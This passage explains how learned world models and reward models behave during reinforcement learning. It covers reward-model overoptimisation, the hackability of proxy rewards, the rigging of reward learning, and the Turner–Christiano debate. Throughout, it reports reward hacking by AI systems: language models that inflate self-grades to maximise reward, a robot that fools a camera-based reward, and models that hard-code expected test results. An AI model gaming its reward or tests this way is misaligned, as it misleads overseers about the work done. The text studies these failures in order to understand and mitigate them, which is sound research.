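Several experiments suggest that the most accurate model isn't always the best one to train on. Eysenbach and colleagues tested their method on a grid where a random move replaced the agent's choice half the time. The method learned faster than Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values, even though Q-learning had a perfect model. The learned model was optimistic, in that it turned the random moves towards the goal. They also reused this model to train agents for three other goals. The model made little difference for two of them, but learning succeeded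 for the third only with the optimistic model.

The method changed for the experiments on simulated robots. The ratio in the altered reward discourages the policy from going where the model is wrong, which is often where it should explore, and including the ratio hurt performance. The robot version therefore keeps the new loss for the model but trains the policy on the original reward. As a result, the model and policy no longer share an objective, and the lower bound no longer applies.

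On three locomotion tasks, this simplified version did about as well as MBPO, which trains its model by maximum likelihood. It did better than MBPO on a set of tasks in which a robotic claw handles objects. Both methods update the policy in the same way, so the difference comes from the model's loss. But that loss makes two changes at once, because it rewards both realistic predictions and high returns. In one task the model wrongly predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it, an error that might help exploration. Eysenbach and colleagues think the gains with the claw probably came from a more accurate model, which would make them evidence for better model fitting more than for optimism.

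*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports learned models that outperform a perfect one, in a task called PanFlute, where the agent must find the right sequence of actions to activate a set of pipe-ends. The paper suggests that a partly trained model predicts some reward for partial success, which guides the agent toward full success. With more training, the predicted reward for partly activated pipes fell. The paper warns that smoothing the reward in this way can make a model-based method look better than expected, and could do harm in other situations.

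A model can also fit its records well but fail on the histories that a policy steers toward. *The Tail and the Judge* (Ramasubramanian, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, studies planners that imagine many action sequences and carry out the one with the highest predicted return. Such a planner tends to choose sequences for which the model is too optimistic. The thesis links the resulting drop in performance to sharpness, meaning how steeply the model's training loss rises when its parameters change slightly. Losses of $50\phi^2$ and $0.5\phi^2$ are both zero at their minimum, but moving $\phi$ by 0.1 from there raises the first to 0.5 and the second to 0.005.

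Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for flatter minima. With $\mathcal{L}_D$ now for the world model's loss on its training data, it solves

$$\min_\phi \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_D(\phi + \delta).$$

Each update takes a trial step of length $\rho$ uphill, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters. The adversary in this problem perturbs the model's parameters and is unrelated to the return.

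Ramasubramanian, Freed and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning by Converging to Flatter Minima*, tested this on simulated humanoid robots, other robots with many joints, and Atari games. They changed how the world model was trained but not the policy or planner. On Atari-100k, a benchmark that allows little experience per game, the mean score relative to humans rose by 27.6%. The gains varied by game, with 315% on Frostbite and 58% on Road Runner. Each experiment had only four or five runs, and training took about 1.7 times as long.

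Their flatter models also predicted values more accurately, so the results suggest that a good fit to the training data is a poor measure of accuracy in the states the policy visits, not that a less accurate model can be more useful. The method helped most when applied to the part of the model that predicts the next state. Applying it to the parts that predict rewards and values did harm, which they attributed to corrupted training targets.

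## What goes wrong when the reward is learned while the policy is trained

A bad score from a reward model can go unnoticed throughout training, and the damage it does depends on how training changes the model's parameters $\phi$. Training can leave $\phi$ fixed, change it to raise the policy's return, refit it to data that the policy produces, or change it to lower the return.

### A fixed reward model and its errors

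With $\phi$ fixed, the policy can raise the learned return only by changing its behaviour. Some changes are real improvements, and others exploit errors in the scores. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the balance shifts as optimisation continues. They used a "gold" reward model in place of people to label comparisons, trained a second reward model on those labels, and then used the gold model to score policies optimised against the second one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold reward first rose in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimised policy from the starting one, then declined.

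An invented example produces the same shape. A program draws $N$ replies from a language model and keeps the one with the highest learned score (best-of-$N$). The replies' true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores every reply correctly except for one in 1,000, which has a quirk that earns it a score of 10 although its true quality is 0.

| Replies drawn, $N$ | Divergence, $\log N - (N-1)/N$ | Chance of keeping a reply with the quirk | Average learned score | Average true quality |
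|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | 99.97% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The reward model is right about 99.9% of replies. Mild selection mostly finds good replies, while strong selection mostly finds the error.

Aouad and colleagues asked how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and two limits apply. The first comes from the divergence. They show that for any $t > 0$ the gain in average true reward is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The best choice of $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which explains the square root in the older measurements. The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ replies and contain no information about any others. If a share $p$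 of replies is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can do no better than find the best of about $2pM$ candidates. Together,

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

This holds however the program uses the comparisons, with or without a reward model. It also implies that more data raises the second limit slowly. With $p = 1$, using 500 times as much data (300,000 comparisons instead of 600) raises it by 37%, from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the permitted divergence grow like $\log(pM)$, because more divergence than that cannot raise the ceiling. The bound doesn't by itself imply that the true reward will fall. If a reward model made the best possible use of the comparisons, the true reward would level off. A fall requires errors like the one in the table.

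Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each reward model they found the $N$, up to 8,192, with the highest gold reward. For the smallest model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak and a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this test barely separates the two. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the larger models. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse, at 57% and 80%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed language model and trained no policy. A policy trained by gradient steps can learn to write replies that the original model would almost never produce.

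The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines at high divergence for DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model.

### Why an unhackable proxy is rare

An engineer might hope to find a proxy reward that is simpler than the true reward but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what this would require. Two reward functions with returns $J_1$ and $J_2$ are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

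$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and raising one return can never lower the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Cleaning more of the rewarded rooms then never leaves the owner worse off, even if the robot skips the kitchen.

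The guarantee fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, so it earns 1 under both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, so it earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. The worse policy therefore scores higher under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Suppose the available policies include a region in which every action probability can vary a little in either direction. Two reward functions that are unhackable on these policies must rank them all identically, unless one of the rewards is constant. This is because expected return is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, and if two linear functions rank points differently anywhere, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if the policies are restricted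 to those that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to those that are nearly deterministic. With a finite set of policies, however, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists.

Almost every learned reward is therefore hackable under this strict definition, which requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, even if training would never move from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that good but complicated behaviour with a low proxy reward is much less worrying than bad behaviour with a high one. Even when the proxy is hackable, a small exact gradient step on it raises the true return if the angle between $\nabla_\theta J$ and $\nabla_\theta J^*$ is less than 90 degrees. Skalse and colleagues conclude that safety requires limiting either the policies or the amount of optimisation.

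### Flipped advantage signs

A policy-gradient step makes a reply more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) assume that reward hacking often happens because the reward model gets the sign of the advantage wrong. Their method, SignCert-PO, reduces the weight of replies whose advantage would change sign if the reward model were slightly different.

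The last layer of a typical reward model computes the score as $w \cdot z + b$, where $z$ is a list of features of the reply, and $w$ and $b$ are parameters. For a group of replies to one prompt, let $\bar z$ be the average of the features. Reply $j$ then has the advantage $A_j = w \cdot (z_j - \bar z)$. Changing $w$ by a vector of length $\epsilon$ changes $A_j$ by at most $\epsilon \|z_j - \bar z\|$, so the smallest change that can flip the sign has length

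$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|z_j - \bar z\|}.$$

The certificate guarantees that no change to $w$ shorter than $\Delta_j$ can flip the sign of $A_j$. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, which gives the least favourable value that any $w$ within distance $\epsilon$ could produce.

Suppose two replies both have an advantage of 1, but their features lie at distances 1 and 4 from the group average. Their certificates are 1 and 0.25. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the multipliers are 0.8 and 0.2. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, they are 0.5 and −1, so the program makes the second reply less likely even though it scored above average. SignCert-PO sets $\epsilon$ in each batch so that a chosen share of replies have certificates below it, and the program reverses the update for those replies. In one set of experiments, that share was 40%.

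The certificate measures how stable the reward model's judgement is, and a stable judgement can still be wrong. If every nearby $w$ overrates flattery, a flattering reply gets a large $\Delta_j$. The certificate also covers only changes to the reward model's last layer. In experiments by Ono and colleagues, replies with larger certificates agreed more often with a gold reward model, and the certificate had a rank correlation of 0.72 with stability under changes to the whole reward model.

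They then trained policies on two tasks, summarising posts and following instructions. The table shows the percentage of replies that the gold model preferred to a human-written reference. The last column shows the best result from three earlier methods in each row.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | SignCert-PO | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 | 47.0 |
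| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 | 78.3 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 | 48.6 |

On instructions, ordinary training left both policies worse than they were at the start, which is overoptimisation in a policy trained by gradient steps. SignCert-PO prevented this and scored highest in five of the six rows. Its gains were largest when the reward model had little preference data. Several margins are small, and many of the results for earlier methods come from a single run. Ono and colleagues also used the gold model to choose the settings for every method, which an engineer without one couldn't do.

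During training on summaries, the ordinary reward model's accuracy on the policy's own replies fell towards 50%, which is no better than guessing. With SignCert-PO it stayed around 60%. SignCert-PO still needs the divergence penalty, because the gold reward collapsed under both methods when the penalty was very small ($\beta = 0.001$).

### A reward model that moves with the policy

If the gradient of the learned return updates $\phi$ with the same sign as $\theta$, the learned return can rise even when behaviour doesn't change. In the two-action problem with $p = 0.9$, a step of size 0.1 along the gradient $(0.9, 0.1)$ raises the learned return by 0.082. After 100 such steps with the policy held fixed, the learned return has risen from 0.9 to 9.1, while the true return is unchanged.

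The rise is harmful because the two scores grow at different rates. The score of the more common action grows faster, which makes the policy choose that action more often. Suppose both scores start at 0 and the policy takes the better action 40% of the time. The worse action's score is higher from the first step, and training then strengthens the policy's preference for that action without any evidence that it is better.

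Models that grade their own work come close to this arrangement, because the same weights produce the answer and its score. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when the grade becomes the reward. (Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.) They trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using REINFORCE with a moving average of past rewards as the baseline. The tasks were classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

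- In "Control", the model wrote an answer, and an external measure of accuracy supplied the reward.
- In "Honest", the model also graded its answer between 0 and 1, but the reward still came from the external measure.
- In "Selfgrade", the model's grade was the reward.

"Honest" and "Selfgrade" used the same prompts, so they differed only in whether the grade had any effect on training.

On summaries, the 8-billion-parameter model's reward in "Selfgrade" rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In "Control", both were about 0.20. The average grade exceeded the average accuracy by 0.92 in "Selfgrade" and by 0.55 in "Honest", so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Making the grade count toward the reward added roughly 0.37. On film reviews, the inflation in "Selfgrade" was only about 0.20. The 7-billion-parameter model inflated its arithmetic grades but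 still got 75% of the sums right, so a model that inflates its grades doesn't always stop doing the task.

The answers can stop improving because REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of the sampled words' log-probability by the grade minus the baseline. Once every grade is close to 1, the baseline is too, so the difference is close to zero for good and bad answers alike.

Africa and Ting also prove that manipulation is optimal if it is always available and always earns the maximum reward, while honest work earns less. The proof assumes most of what it concludes, so the experiment is more informative. However, the experiment is small, and writing a high grade is about the easiest manipulation possible. "Honest" corresponds to the stop-gradient row in the table of signs, where the return does not influence $\phi$. Blocking that influence removed the extra inflation but did not make the grades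 accurate.

### When the policy can steer what the reward model learns

Fresh feedback can correct a reward model's errors, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues. But if the feedback depends on what the policy does, the policy's actions also help to determine the reward. Armstrong and colleagues study an agent that learns its reward and pursues it within the same episode. They describe the learning process, $\rho$, by the probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ that it settles on reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$. With $\xi$ for the agent's prior beliefs about the environment, the value of a policy $\pi$ is

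$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h).$$

The history appears twice. It earns the reward, and it also determines which reward applies.

In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. Succeeding as a banker is easy and earns a reward of 10, while being a doctor earns 1. The child already knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, whichever career is right.

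| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Value under the banker reward | 9 | 10 |
| Value under the doctor reward | 0 | 1 |
| Value under the reward that the child then adopts | 9 | 1 |

The child asks the mother, even though asking the father is better under either fixed reward. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. An unbiased gradient doesn't prevent it. If the child asks the mother with probability $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta) = 0.5$, the gradient of $V$ is 0.25 × (9 − 1) = 2, whereas under either fixed reward it would be 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25. Sampling more histories only makes the estimate of 2 more precise.

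They define two properties that rule out this kind of steering to different degrees. Let $e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$ be the average reward function that the process arrives at after history $h$. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history $h_m$ onwards,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h) \quad \text{is the same for every policy } \pi.$$

In an unriggable process, the agent may learn something, but it can't push the average result in a direction it chooses. The process in the example is riggable because asking the mother gives the banker reward and asking the father gives the doctor reward, so the agent can choose the result by choosing whom to ask.

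The stronger property requires that learning only uncovers a fact about the environment. A process is uninfluenceable if there are fixed probabilities $P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$ for the reward in each possible environment $\mu$, such that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

The history then affects beliefs about the reward only by providing evidence about $\mu$. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals which of two possible worlds the child is in.

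Suppose instead that each parent's answer is an independent coin toss between "banker" and "doctor". The chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is not uninfluenceable, because the environment alone doesn't determine the reward. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the reward depends on which parent the child asks.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the average of an agent's future beliefs equals its present belief whatever the agent does. The main theorem is a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward after every history. For the two coin tosses, the matching process uses invented mixtures of the banker reward $R_B$ and the doctor reward $R_D$. If both parents would say "banker",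 the reward is $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$. If they would disagree, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$. After the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely and average to $R_B$, the same as in the original process.

Despite this equivalence, an agent in an unriggable process can still gain by manipulating its reward. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, where a coin toss decides both which side it plays and whether it is rewarded for a white win or a black win. Normally, it is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance of each reward remains 50%, so the process is unriggable, but the agent gains by swapping because losing on purpose is easier than winning. An uninfluenceable process with the same average rewards would lead to the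 same behaviour.

Unriggable processes rule out sacrificing reward with certainty, but for any riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions makes the optimal policy do so.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. Every move cost 0.1, and an agent that had asked nobody gave each career a weight of one half. They compared an ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" one whose reward was whatever the mother would have answered if asked. They took her answer to be correct:

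| What the agent believes about the parents | Ordinary agent, value by its own reward | Ordinary agent, true value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Two independent coin tosses | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, on either career | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer that it could already predict. In the second, it avoids both parents, because if it heard "doctor", it would no longer get half of the banker reward.

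In practice, the simplest way to meet the stronger condition is to collect the comparisons before training and then freeze $\phi$. No action of the policy can change a frozen reward, but the policy can exploit its errors. To keep learning safely, an engineer could let a separate, fixed policy generate the behaviour that people judge. The current policy would then have no influence on the answers, although the answers might not cover its latest behaviour. The counterfactual construction generalises this. It replaces the reward learned from the agent's own history with the average reward that a chosen default policy would have led to in the same environment:

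$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

It requires predicting what people would have answered under that default policy. Armstrong and colleagues add that any process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so engineers would have to settle many details in advance, including what counts as asking someone a question.

Ordinary policy-gradient training gives some protection against the policy learning to attract favourable feedback. If the program holds $\phi$ fixed during each batch and refits it afterwards, the policy's gradient contains no term for how the policy's actions affect the reward model's next update. Differentiating through that update, so that the policy anticipates it, adds the term. The same kind of term helped with the thermostat's crude world model, but with a reward model it can reward the policy for attracting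 favourable feedback.

Leaving the term out removes the incentive to steer, but the same result can still come about in other ways. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that tricked the reward model by moving between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. If such an image also fools the people who compare the clips, their new comparisons confirm the error instead of correcting it.

### A reward model that moves against the policy

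Training the policy to raise the learned return and the reward model to lower it, with opposite signs on the same term, prevents the reward model from inflating the policy's return. The usual worry is that the reward model then lowers the reward for good behaviour simply because the policy now produces it, and the arithmetic supports this. With a linear last layer, changing the weights $w$ changes the learned return in proportion to the policy's average features $\mathbb{E}[z]$. The worst $w$ within distance $\epsilon$ of the fitted one is therefore shifted directly against $\mathbb{E}[z]$, which lowers the return by $\epsilon \|\mathbb{E}[z]\|$.

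Suppose one feature is 1 for correct replies and another is 1 for flattering replies. The reward model gives them weights of 1 and 0.2, although flattery is worth nothing. The policy is correct 90% of the time and flattering 10% of the time. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the weights fall to about 0.70 and 0.17. Correctness loses nine times as much weight as flattery because the policy's replies are correct nine times as often as they are flattering.

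Subtracting a reference policy's return changes the direction to the difference between the two policies' average features. The adversary therefore penalises change from the reference, even when that change is an improvement. If the reference is correct 60% of the time and equally flattering, the whole penalty falls on correctness, where the policy has improved. If the reference is equally correct but less flattering, the whole penalty falls on flattery.

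Ono and colleagues make a related criticism of using one worst-case reward for all replies. They prove that it adds a single correction to the policy's gradient, whose direction doesn't depend on which replies have reliable scores. They also tested one such method, AdvPO, which trains the policy on a pessimistic reward from a region around the fitted one. AdvPO beat ordinary training in five of the six settings, once by only 0.1 points. In the sixth, summaries with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its win rate was 58.1%, compared with 66.9% for ordinary training. The experiments didn't measure whether good replies in particular lost score, so that part of the worry is supported only by argument.

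A data-fit term limits the harm where there is evidence. Suppose it adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda_i}{2}(w_i - \hat w_i)^2$ for moving weight $i$ away from its fitted value $\hat w_i$, with a larger $\lambda_i$ for features that many comparisons test. If the policy shows feature $i$ more often than the reference does, by $\delta_i$, the adversary's best response lowers that weight by $\delta_i / \lambda_i$. With $\delta = 0.3$, the weight on correctness falls by 0.03 if $\lambda = 10$, while the weight on a rarely tested feature with $\lambda = 0.5$ falls by 0.6. AdvPO similarly uses the reward model's training data to shape the region from which its adversary chooses a reward.

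This directs the pessimism towards behaviour that nobody has judged, where exploitable errors are most likely but where a new and better kind of reply would also appear. The adversary treats both the same way until someone compares them. Collecting those comparisons from the current policy can correct the pessimism about the good reply, but it also lets the policy's behaviour influence what the reward model learns.

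The changing reward also makes training hard to monitor. The learned return can fall while the policy improves, because $\phi$ has changed, and at equilibrium the scores may be flat. An engineer needs a measure that the adversary can't change, such as a separate frozen reward model or human comparisons of replies from successive checkpoints.

### What an unbiased gradient implies about a system's goals

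An unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected return does not determine what the trained system will try to do. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that people often confuse the training objective with the trained system's goal. In policy-gradient methods, the reward multiplies the score, so it sets how strongly each update reinforces the preceding behaviour. The formula does not require the system to represent reward or to want it. Turner uses "reward optimiser" for an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He expects that training will not usually produce one.

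In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever computations led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still won't have been reinforced for thinking about the button. It may even avoid pressing it, because the resulting updates would make it care less about rubbish.

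Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing systems that seek it, contrary to a common objection, because selection equally favours everything that accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for seeking reward. He also points to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but did not produce people whose main aim is to pass them on.

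Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment under the essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should then favour the reward-seeking policy over time. He accepted that this isn't a theorem, but considered a lower loss strong initial evidence about what training will find. He thought the comparison with people was weak, because much besides reinforcement learning shapes human motives.

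Much of the disagreement is about exploration. Suppose pressing the button gives a reward of 100, completing the task gives 1, and the policy presses the button once in a million episodes. The average gradient towards pressing it is about 0.0001, and with 1,000 episodes per batch, about one batch in a thousand contains a press. The gradient estimate is unbiased, but a whole training run may contain no update that favours the button. Turner adds that a system that understands its own training could deliberately avoid pressing it.

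Christiano replied that no rare action is necessary, because reward and task completion differ even in ordinary episodes unless the reward signal is perfect. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, gave the example of human ratings, where an AI can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will score highest. The errors of learned reward models support Christiano's premise, since they give training many chances to reinforce behaviour that earns reward without doing the task. But these errors don't show that the system will pursue reward in general. A policy could learn one trick, such as writing longer answers, with no concept of reward. Steve Byrnes proposed a weaker version of Turner's claim, that an agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward.

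Turner returned to the question after language models began to exploit their training tasks frequently. He separated two meanings of "reward hacking". In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to score well, for instance by writing the expected test results directly into a program. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He classified nearly all the observed cases as specification gaming, which his original argument hadn't ruled out.

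He also conceded that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so the updates may strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously. Settling the matter would take tests that force a choice between the task and the reward, because a system pursuing either one can behave the same way when the two coincide. Even a model that writes about getting a high reward may only mean doing the task well.
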